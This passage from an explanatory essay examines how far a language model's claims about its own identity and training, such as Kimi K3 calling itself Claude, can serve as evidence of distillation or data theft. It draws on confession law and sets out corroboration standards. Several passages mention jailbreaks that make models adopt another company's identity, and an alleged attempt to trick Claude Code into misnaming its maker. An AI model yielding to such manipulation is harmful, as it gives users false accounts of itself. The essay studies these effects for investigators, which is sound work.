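A developer can also fine-tune on a public dataset of another model's outputs, such as ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. In that case, other companies' models trained on the same dataset should make the same claim, and a search of the dataset should find similar wording. The training data would contain another model's outputs even if the developer had never queried that model. Lee and colleagues took some of their test questions from ShareGPT, so a model could score high on similarity just because it was trained on that dataset.

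K3 claimed to be Claude in one of ten attempts even when the researchers told it in the system prompt that it was Kimi, compared with four of ten without that instruction. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. The lack of an instruction may explain why a model has to guess its name, but something else must explain why it guesses Claude.

If a jailbreak has given the model a role, the name it gives may be the character's. The name should then change with the role, and it usually does. The same researchers told models that they were some other company's assistant, and in 29 of 38 combinations the model accepted the new identity at least 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten attempts. Models also changed their claimed knowledge cutoffs to match the new name. Lee and colleagues also found role-play among their false positives, including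 answers in which DeepSeek-V3 spoke as a character called ChatGPT.

Some of Qwen-Max's answers are harder to explain this way. It refused to play the role and then introduced itself as Claude, apparently speaking as itself. The wording closely resembled Claude's reply to a jailbreak. Qwen-Max mentioned Claude in 32 percent of the answers that counted toward its strict score.

The questioner may also have suggested the name, just as Heaton supplied the details of ChatGPT's confession. If so, a different name in the question should produce a different answer, and a neutral question should produce neither name. Lee and colleagues tested for this with a third score, which ignored answers to prompts containing identity-related words. DeepSeek-V3 scored 25 percent on the strict measure and 7 percent on this one. Suggestion could therefore explain most of its false claims, but not the remaining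 7 percent.

Finally, the answer might really have come from the model named in it. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports that Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the responses. If customers also received those responses, some may have been talking to Claude under another name. If the weights of the model being tested are public, an investigator can rule this out by downloading them and running the model on a separate computer.

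### When a wrong name shifts the odds

A wrong name still has some value as evidence despite these alternatives. Its strength depends on how much more often a model gives that name if it has learned from the other model's answers.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that comes close to measuring this. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several models and removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. They then fine-tuned copies of the same open model on each set. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on human-written answers. The table shows how often the base version of OLMo 3 32B claimed each identity after fine-tuning.

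| Claimed identity | After that model's answers | After human answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (answers from Claude Sonnet 4) | 52.8% | 2.8% | 19 |
| GPT (answers from GPT-4o) | 70.5% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

A model's claim to be Claude was strong evidence that it had been trained on Claude's answers. A claim to be GPT was hardly any evidence of training on GPT's answers, because the base model had learned so much about ChatGPT from the web that it often gave that name without such training.

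The experiment also answers a common objection to the distillation theory, that a company copying Claude would delete or replace the name. The models learned the name even though it never appeared in the fine-tuning data. They had apparently learned from pretraining text what Claude's writing looks like and that its author calls itself Claude. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in a crude "caveman" style, the effect almost disappeared in two of three models.

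The ratio of 19 applies only to this model and this alternative. A model pretrained on many more Claude conversations would give the name more often even without distillation. Fine-tuning on human-written answers in Claude's style might have the same effect. Post-trained models varied widely, and some hardly changed. Training on answers from GPT-5.5 also had little effect on OLMo's claims, so a model that gives its own name correctly could still be heavily distilled. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once. They consider answers to direct questions about identity weak evidence and are unsure whether their method can detect distillation.

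A model that calls itself Claude may not have learned much else from Claude. Training a large post-trained Qwen model for one pass on only 1,000 of Claude's answers raised the rate at which it called itself Claude to 40.3 percent, compared with 4.0 percent in the control. But the model didn't adopt Claude's politics. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, while Claude hedged in all of its own.

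More specific details could be stronger evidence. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 at about the same time, and *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* summarizes his results. When he supplied the beginning of its answer, K3 continued with the full technical names of particular Claude versions, including their dates. It wouldn't have produced those from a vague impression of famous chatbots. But real Claude models never use these names for themselves, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's answers about its identity. Anthropic's service labels its responses with such names, so K3 could have learned them from responses collected on a large scale, but it could also have learned them from public code, where programmers use the same names.

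Greenblatt's controls are more useful. None of the 48 samples from each Qwen and GPT reference model contained a claim to be Claude. However, most of K3's claims came in response to a single phrasing of the question, so they don't amount to many independent pieces of evidence.

K3's style doesn't settle which model it comes from either. In tests designed to elicit lies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began 88 percent of its answers with phrases such as "I want to be direct with you," compared with 11 percent for K3. K3 used dashes in 95 percent of its answers, close to GPT-5.2's 92 percent, while Sonnet used none. The researchers picked these habits by hand, so the comparison is only exploratory.

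### Three separate accusations

People who quote a wrong name often run together three claims:

- The training data contained the other model's outputs.
- The developer collected those outputs deliberately.
- The model is a copy of the other model's weights.

A wrong name is mainly evidence about training data. If K3 calls itself Claude, that may raise the probability that Claude's outputs were somewhere in its training data, but it doesn't show whether they came from a planned campaign or from a batch of web pages that happened to include them. A wrong name is no better as evidence of copied weights, because a relabeled copy of another company's model might well give the original model's name, but so might an independent model trained on 1,000 of the original's answers.

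Each claim needs its own evidence, and better evidence exists for all three.

### Logs, watermarks and weights

The best evidence of deliberate collection comes from the company whose model answered the questions. It can search its records for accounts that send similar requests at similar times, especially long series of questions that cover a subject systematically. It can then look for payment details or network addresses that connect the accounts to a developer. These records can't show what the developer did with the answers, so the investigator still needs evidence from the suspected model.

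A watermark can provide evidence that one model was trained on another's output. As a model writes, its operator can use a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves and slightly favor one of them. Readers won't notice, but a model trained on enough of this text can pick up the same preference. Suppose an investigator collects 10,000 tokens from the suspected model, and the key could have influenced the test only through that model's training. By chance, about 5,000 tokens should fall in the favored half, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 would be six standard deviations above that, which would happen by luck about once in a billion tests.

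Watermarking works for much the same reason as hiding a random number in a newspaper article, because nobody else has reason to reproduce the pattern. But detecting the watermark shows only that watermarked text reached the training data, perhaps because users had posted it online. If the operator gave each group of accounts its own key, the watermark could also show which group's requests had produced the text. A developer can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers before training on them.

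Without a watermark, an investigator can compare how two models behave on many prompts that have no single right answer. Suppose the suspected model chooses the same next word as its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 such prompts, while unrelated models of similar age and ability do so on about 500. If the prompts are independent, chance would typically change that count by only about 16, so the two models almost certainly have something in common. It could be shared weights, training on one model's outputs, or a third source that both learned from. The result doesn't show which model came first, though release dates may. And if the unrelated models learned from very different text, the suspected model will look derived from the supposed parent even when it isn't.

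The best way to find out whether one model is a copy of another is to compare their weights. Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained separately have very different weights even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. An investigator can line up the corresponding layers and calculate the correlation between their weights, which should be close to zero for unrelated models and close to one for a lightly modified copy. Someone could disguise a copy by rearranging the units within each layer, which needn't affect the model's behavior, so the investigator has to match up the units before calculating the correlation.

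Distillation alone wouldn't produce such a correlation, because the new model has its own weights and learns only from text. The test is therefore good at distinguishing copied weights from copied answers. But it requires both models' weights, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models secret. In a dispute over a closed model, a court might have to appoint an expert to compare the weights.

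### The accusations against six Chinese companies

The public evidence for US accusations of distillation has been mainly account activity. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation, and the White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

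On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies hid their requests behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the detail about each company unusually specific.

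The agencies' summary and their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that each company targeted, but reproduce no logs, account records or test results as proof. They also don't cite any model's statements about itself. K3's claims to be Claude featured in the public argument about Moonshot, but the agencies' case is about who sent requests to American models.

Some of the dates are also puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period they give is wrong.

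Outsiders can't check the companies' figures either. SCSP, a US think tank, supports action against adversarial distillation, but its October report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, describes the counts as allegations by the providers that nobody has independently verified. The report also says that Chinese models' rapid progress doesn't prove distillation, and that not every customer of a transfer station is training a model. If the agencies relied on the same companies' records, their advisory doesn't independently confirm the earlier accusations.

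Heavy use can also have other explanations. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Anthropic's terms may forbid that, but it isn't distillation. The agencies add that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product. If that worked, Claude would have named the wrong company because a user had told it to, so its answer would not have been evidence about its training.

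China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), which adds that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, and defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use themselves. That defense is about whether distillation is acceptable, so it would matter even if every allegation were true.

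A Moonshot employee had offered a more specific defense in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the employee's sarcastic reply that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. This is a good argument against Fable's answers having shaped all of K3's training, but a weaker one against their use in a last round of fine-tuning, which can be short. It also doesn't apply to the older Claude models that the agencies list. K3's claims to be Claude don't show which version it learned from, if any, because models in the fine-tuning experiment usually named an older and more famous member of the right family than the one they had learned from.

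## The corroboration an investigator should require

The US agencies' case against Moonshot doesn't rely on K3's statements about itself. Similarly, American courts generally won't convict someone on a confession made outside court unless other evidence supports it.

The oldest form of the rule, known as the corpus delicti rule (Latin for "body of the crime"), requires prosecutors to show, with evidence other than the confession, that a crime took place. According to *State v. Mauchley*, a 2003 decision by Utah's Supreme Court, many historians trace it to an English case of 1660, in which a false confession to the murder of a missing man led to three executions, and the man later turned up alive.

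The rule guards against confessions to crimes that never happened, but it does little for an innocent person who confesses to a real one. In *Smith v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that prosecutors originally had to prove only that someone had inflicted the violence, and could then use the confession to establish who. The rule would not have helped the teenagers in the Central Park case, because someone had clearly attacked the jogger.

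The rule can also block convictions when a confession may well be true. In 2004, an Arizona appeals court overturned a mother's murder conviction because prosecutors had no independent proof of a crime, although she had voluntarily confessed to smothering her baby. States disagree about whether the protection justifies losing such convictions. The Michigan Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in *People v. McMahan* (1996), while South Dakota's highest court, in an opinion by Zinter (2015), accepted evidence of a confession's trustworthiness as an alternative to independent proof of the crime.

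### Evidence that a statement is trustworthy

Federal courts use that alternative. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Opper v. United States* (1954) requires "substantial independent evidence" that the statement is trustworthy. The statement and the other evidence together must then prove every part of the offense.

Opper supplied goggles for Air Force survival kits. He admitted giving $1,000 to an Air Force employee who had recommended them, but called it a loan. A phone record, a check and an airline ticket supported his account of the payment. They didn't show that the employee had done anything in return, so prosecutors had to prove that separately. In the same way, evidence that a model has memorized a document doesn't show how its developer got it.

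The court required corroboration even though Opper had been trying to clear himself. An investigator should also require corroboration for a model's denials, since Šekrst found that training can produce a denial as easily as an affirmation.

Smith was charged with tax evasion. Prosecutors had to show that he owned little at the end of 1945 and that his later wealth therefore came from income he hadn't reported. A government agent testified about Smith's modest earlier jobs, but knew about them only from Smith. The U.S. Supreme Court held that what Smith had told the agent also needed corroboration, and found it in his tax history from before the years in question. A model's confirmation of its own earlier answer has the same weakness as the agent's testimony.

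Tax evasion also has no equivalent of a dead body, because nobody can show that the crime took place without showing who committed it. Similarly, a claim about a model's hidden aims may involve no separate event to establish first, so an investigator has to look for evidence that supports the statement itself.

This approach can work for models only if the investigator corroborates each claim separately. If records confirm part of a suspect's story, we have some reason to believe the rest, because the suspect presumably remembers both parts. But a model can copy one sentence from a document and invent the next. The AuditBench models trained on fictional evaluation reports, for example, might combine a true confession with a false history.

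### Details only the offender should know

Scottish courts can find corroboration in the details of a confession if those details show special knowledge of the crime. In the High Court of Justiciary's *Manuel v. H. M. Advocate* (1958), Peter Manuel had confessed to several murders. He led police to where he had buried one victim, Isabelle Cooke, and to where he had hidden one of her shoes. His lawyer argued that these finds were too closely tied to the confession to corroborate it. The judges disagreed, and quoted an older authority's example of a thief who tells an officer which bush the stolen goods are under.

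Manuel's information is strong evidence because the police could hardly have told him where the body was before they had found it. But Scottish courts have also accepted special knowledge when the police already knew the detail. In such cases the police can pass the detail to the suspect, as George Whitmore's false confession shows. The Scottish lawyer John Scott describes a consultation on whether special knowledge should be "more special than at present."

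An investigator questioning a model should use held-back details, facts the questioner can check but hasn't revealed. Better still, a colleague can keep these details sealed until the questioning is over, so that the questioner doesn't know them either.

### How the questioner got the statement

England and Wales generally don't require corroboration of a confession. Section 76 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead requires courts to consider how the confession was obtained. If the defense argues that it may have resulted from oppression, or from something said or done that was likely to make a confession unreliable, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did not. If they fail, the court excludes the confession even if it may be true, though prosecutors can still use facts the police discovered because of it.

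The part about reliability concerns any confession the suspect might have made in those circumstances. A judge therefore has to estimate, usually without measurements, how the questioning would tend to affect what a suspect says. An investigator can measure this effect in language models by asking the same questions, under the same pressure, of models for which the claim is known to be false.

The ban on oppression is also meant to protect suspects from mistreatment and deter the police from mistreating them, which is why it applies even to true confessions. The Scottish judges in Manuel's case likewise stressed that nobody is bound to incriminate himself. These are good reasons for excluding a person's confession, but they don't help to determine whether a model's statement is true. An investigator can give a jailbroken answer whatever weight the evidence supports, and needn't throw out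 a recited document just because a jailbreak produced it.

The Supreme Court's reasons in *Smith* apply much better to models, because most concern error. The court noted that pressure can distort what a suspect says even when the confession counts as voluntary, that some people confess falsely without any pressure, and that the average juror has little experience of either. Models also give false accounts with and without pressure, as ChatGPT did for Heaton and Grok did after its suspension. Jurors probably know even less about what causes a chatbot's answers than about false confessions. The court added that sound police work must go beyond the suspect's own words.

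### Getting a model's statement into court

Suppose a plaintiff wants to show an American jury a chat log in which a company's model generated the claim that the company trained it on stolen files. The company might object that this is hearsay, which the federal rules define as a person's statement made outside the trial and offered to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker.

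The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. It reasons that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay, and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Asking a chatbot follow-up questions would be a poor substitute, because a model often changes its answer when someone objects, whether or not the answer was right.

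The plaintiff might instead call the log an admission by the company. The rules let a party use its opponent's own statements, including statements by employees and agents about matters within their jobs. A chatbot is not an employee or agent in the usual sense, although a plaintiff could argue that the company deployed it to speak to customers. That argument is weakest for an extracted statement, because the company had trained the model not to make it. Even if a court accepted the argument, that would do little to show that the statement was true, since courts admit a party's own statements without requiring that the speaker had firsthand knowledge.

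Most of these difficulties disappear if the plaintiff presents the output as a trace of the model's training. If a model recites a confidential memo, the reproduced text is evidence about that training, whether or not anything in the memo is true.

The plaintiff also has to show that the log is genuine, which is separate from whether the model's answer is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo to the Committee that criticized an existing rule on machine output for confusing the two. The Committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, under which a party that produced evidence of AI fabrication could force its opponent to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The rule would do little about fake chat logs, because anyone can make one in an ordinary text editor without AI.

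Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, just as the party would for a human expert. The current draft normally requires an expert to explain the system, but makes an exception for other strong proof of reliability, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

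The rule isn't in force and may never be. The Committee published a first version for comment in August 2025, revised it, and decided in May 2026 not to advance it yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The Committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

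Some critics of the rule think it addresses a problem that doesn't exist. In hearing testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported searching for cases in which someone tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert and finding none as of January. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the Committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

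Even if courts adopted the draft rule, it might not cover a model's account of its own training, because a person who said "the company used these files" would usually be testifying to a fact, not giving an expert opinion. The draft is still useful to an investigator because the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists what a judge should consider, including whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, which records the system keeps or deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access.

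### A procedure for questioning a model

An investigator should first write down the exact claim, the other ways a model could come to make it, and the answers that will count for or against it. Otherwise, the investigator could easily decide afterward that a vague answer was a match. The investigator should also search the web at this stage for the details they plan to hold back, because a model could have learned any published detail from a public page.

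An investigator should start with open questions, with web search turned off and, if possible, no system prompt. "What kinds of text did you learn from?" gives the model less to repeat than "Did your developer train you on our emails?" If the model mentions the firm in reply to an open question, the questioner didn't suggest it, though the answer may still be false. Each topic needs a new conversation, since a model can carry a detail from one answer into the next.

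The investigator can then ask direct questions, but they need decoys. Asking about a single firm is like asking a witness whether the person in the dock committed the crime, because the witness knows which answer the court expects and has nobody else to choose from. In an identity parade, a witness who is guessing will often pick one of the stand-ins. An investigator can get the same protection by asking about the real firm and several invented ones in random order. David MacKenzie's confession to an invented murder helped to discredit his other confessions, and a model's statement that its developer trained it on the emails of a nonexistent company would cast similar doubt on its other statements about its training.

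A good held-back detail is specific and hard to guess, and the firm has never published it. A randomly chosen project code or an odd misspelling is better than the chief executive's name. The investigator should also write similar false details beforehand, so that a scorer can see how often the model produces those instead. The investigator must keep the real detail out of the conversation. Typing it into a commercial chatbot also gives it to the developer, which may train later models on the conversation, so a detail may be usable only once.

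The investigator should then ask the same questions of models for which the claim is false. Ideally, the comparison model would be identical except that its developer had left out the disputed data. Outsiders rarely have such a model, but they may be able to use a version released before the emails were written, and models from other developers. Asking the comparison models about AI systems in general can also show whether an answer is just a common belief about how companies train AI.

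These comparisons need more questions than people usually ask. If a model answers yes to none of 60 false claims, its true rate of false yeses could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even if the model always answered yes to true claims, this result would support a likelihood ratio of only about 20. Showing a ratio of 200 would take about 600 false claims with no yes answers. Asking the model for a randomly chosen detail that the investigator has held back takes fewer questions, because the investigator can calculate the chance of a lucky guess from the number of plausible alternatives.

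Investigators should apply pressure last, if at all, because it can influence everything that follows in the conversation. An investigator who uses a jailbreak on the suspected model must also use it on the comparison models and when asking about the invented claims. In Russano's experiment, only the results for innocent students showed how much the tactics increased false confessions.

The investigator should record every attempt, including refusals, wrong answers and abandoned conversations, along with the date, the model version, the settings, any system prompt and whether the model could search the web. Someone else should be able to repeat the test from this record, although the developer may have changed the model by then.

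Finally, whoever scores the transcripts shouldn't know the expected answer, which model produced which transcript, or which of the listed details are real. A scorer who knows the code name is "Heron" may accept an answer about water birds. Another colleague who hasn't seen the model's answers should check the supporting evidence, because witnesses and experts who know about a confession tend to interpret other evidence to fit it.

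### The minimum for each kind of claim

Different claims need different evidence. The table gives the least that an investigator should require before treating a claim as established.

| Claim | Minimum corroboration |
|---|---|
| Current instructions | The operator's copy of the prompt for the same product and date. If there is none, the same wording in repeated new conversations, a test without the system prompt to rule out memorized text, and behavior that fits the alleged instruction |
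| A quoted training document | A long, unpredictable match with an original that existed before the questioning, and a full log that rules out pasted text and web search |
| Knowledge cutoff | Accuracy on dated events, measured without web search and with nothing in the prompt that gives the answers away |
| Presence of a particular source in the training data | A recital or held-back detail that the model couldn't plausibly have learned elsewhere, with results from comparison models |
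| Maker or parent model | For the maker, records of who runs the service and trained the model. For a parent model, account logs together with a watermark or behavioral comparison, or a comparison of weights if the claim is copying |
| Training methods and events | The developer's training records, or an account from someone who worked on the training, supported by documents |
| Hidden aims | Behavior that fits the aim in several situations where it would matter, compared with a similar model that lacks the aim |

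Tests for hidden aims must include situations where the alleged aim and ordinary helpfulness would lead to different behavior. If the alleged aim is to promote the model's developer, for example, the investigator could ask for a product recommendation when a competitor's product is clearly better. A confession doesn't reduce the number of tests needed, though it may help the investigator decide which to run first.

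Outsiders can often meet the requirements for quoted documents and knowledge cutoffs without the developer's help. They can rarely do so for training methods and events, because different methods can produce the same behavior in a model.

### The private emails

In an invented case, a small engineering firm suspects that an AI company trained a model on the firm's private emails. The firm puts the probability at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, based on what it knows about the AI company's data suppliers.

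An employee then posts a screenshot in which the model outputs "yes" when asked whether it was trained on the firm's emails. The employee had asked 20 times and kept only the best answer. If the model outputs "yes" for true and false claims at the same rates as in the earlier private archive example, the screenshot has a likelihood ratio of only 1.56, which raises the probability that the model was trained on the emails from 5 percent to about 8 percent.

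The firm now hires an investigator, who learns that one project had a randomly chosen code name that appeared only in internal emails. A colleague seals the name in an envelope. The questioner, who doesn't know it, gives the model a neutral description of the project and asks once for the code name. Suppose a model trained on the emails would get it right 40 percent of the time, and any other model would guess it 0.2 percent of the time. The model gets it right. The ratio is 40 divided by 0.2, or 200, and the calculation becomes:

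1/19 × 1.56 × 200 ≈ 16.4

Odds of 16.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 94 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from the code name. If the model had gotten it wrong, the probability would have dropped only from about 8 percent to 5 percent, because even a model trained on the emails would miss the name 60 percent of the time.

The investigator then discovers that the code name may have reached the model another way. The employee might have mentioned it earlier in the same conversation, or a contractor might have listed the project on a public résumé. Suppose a model that picked up the name either way would repeat it 40 percent of the time, the same rate as a model trained on the emails. The table shows how the chance of such a leak changes the result.

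| Chance that the name leaked | Likelihood ratio of the match | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 94% |
| 1% | 67 | 85% |
| 10% | 9.6 | 44% |
| 100% | 1 | 8% |

If the name certainly leaked, the match is not evidence and the firm is back at 8 percent. Even a one-in-ten chance of a leak brings the probability below half. The chance of a lucky guess was only 0.2 percent, so the investigator should spend much more effort on ruling out leaks than on finding a name that is even harder to guess.

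A second code name wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both names leaked together, for example on the same résumé, and the model gets both right. Guessing both by luck is practically impossible, but the combined ratio rises only from 9.6 to 10, and the probability from 44 percent to 45. The second detail should come from a different part of the firm's correspondence, so that no single leak could explain both.

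Even at 94 percent, the firm has evidence only that its emails were in the training data. A hacker might have posted them online, a former employee might have sold them, or someone might have pasted them into the company's chatbot. To accuse the company of taking them, the firm needs evidence about how they got there, such as its own server logs or the company's purchase records.

### When the developer discloses little

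One objection to this standard is that it rewards secrecy. A company that hides its training data also hides the best corroboration, and benefits when investigators can't meet the standard. Šekrst traced OLMo 2's statements to particular training stages, but she notes that outsiders can't do this for a frontier model. The Supreme Court in *Smith* also warned that a corroboration rule could do more harm than the errors it prevents.

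The objection has some force for claims about training methods, which outsiders may never be able to confirm. An investigator who can't confirm such a claim should report it as unproven, not as false. But a company's secrecy doesn't make its model's statements any more reliable. A lower standard would mostly let through more confabulations, some of them about companies that had done nothing wrong.

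Disclosure is a better remedy. A court can order a company to search its training data for the disputed emails, or let a neutral expert search it without publishing the rest of the data. If the developer won't cooperate, an investigator can still use the held-back detail, because it relies mainly on the accuser's own records.

A refusal to run a simple search may itself be evidence. Suppose a company that had used the emails would refuse 70 percent of the time, and one that hadn't would refuse 40 percent of the time to protect legitimate secrets. The refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1.75 and would raise the probability that the firm used the emails from 8 percent to about 13 percent, which is more than the screenshot contributed.

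### Opening an inquiry

A more persuasive objection is that people don't need proof to start investigating. Police follow up anonymous tips they could never use in court, and a journalist can call a company about a rumor. By the same reasoning, an extracted statement might justify an inquiry even if it can't support a finding.

That is right, but the statement often contributes less to the decision than it seems to. Suppose a search would cost the firm $2,000 and always find a real leak, and that finding one now would save $100,000. The search is then worth doing whenever the probability of a leak is above 2 percent. The firm's estimate was already 5 percent before the employee asked the model anything, so it should have searched without the screenshot. The screenshot would have changed the decision only if that earlier estimate had been between about 1.3 and 2 percent.

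An extracted statement is most useful as a lead when it points to something specific that an investigator can check. If the model names a public dataset, someone can search it for the emails. Finding them there would be evidence in its own right, just as the buried shoe would have been evidence however the police had found it. If the emails aren't there, little has been lost, provided that nobody publicly accused the company before the search was finished.
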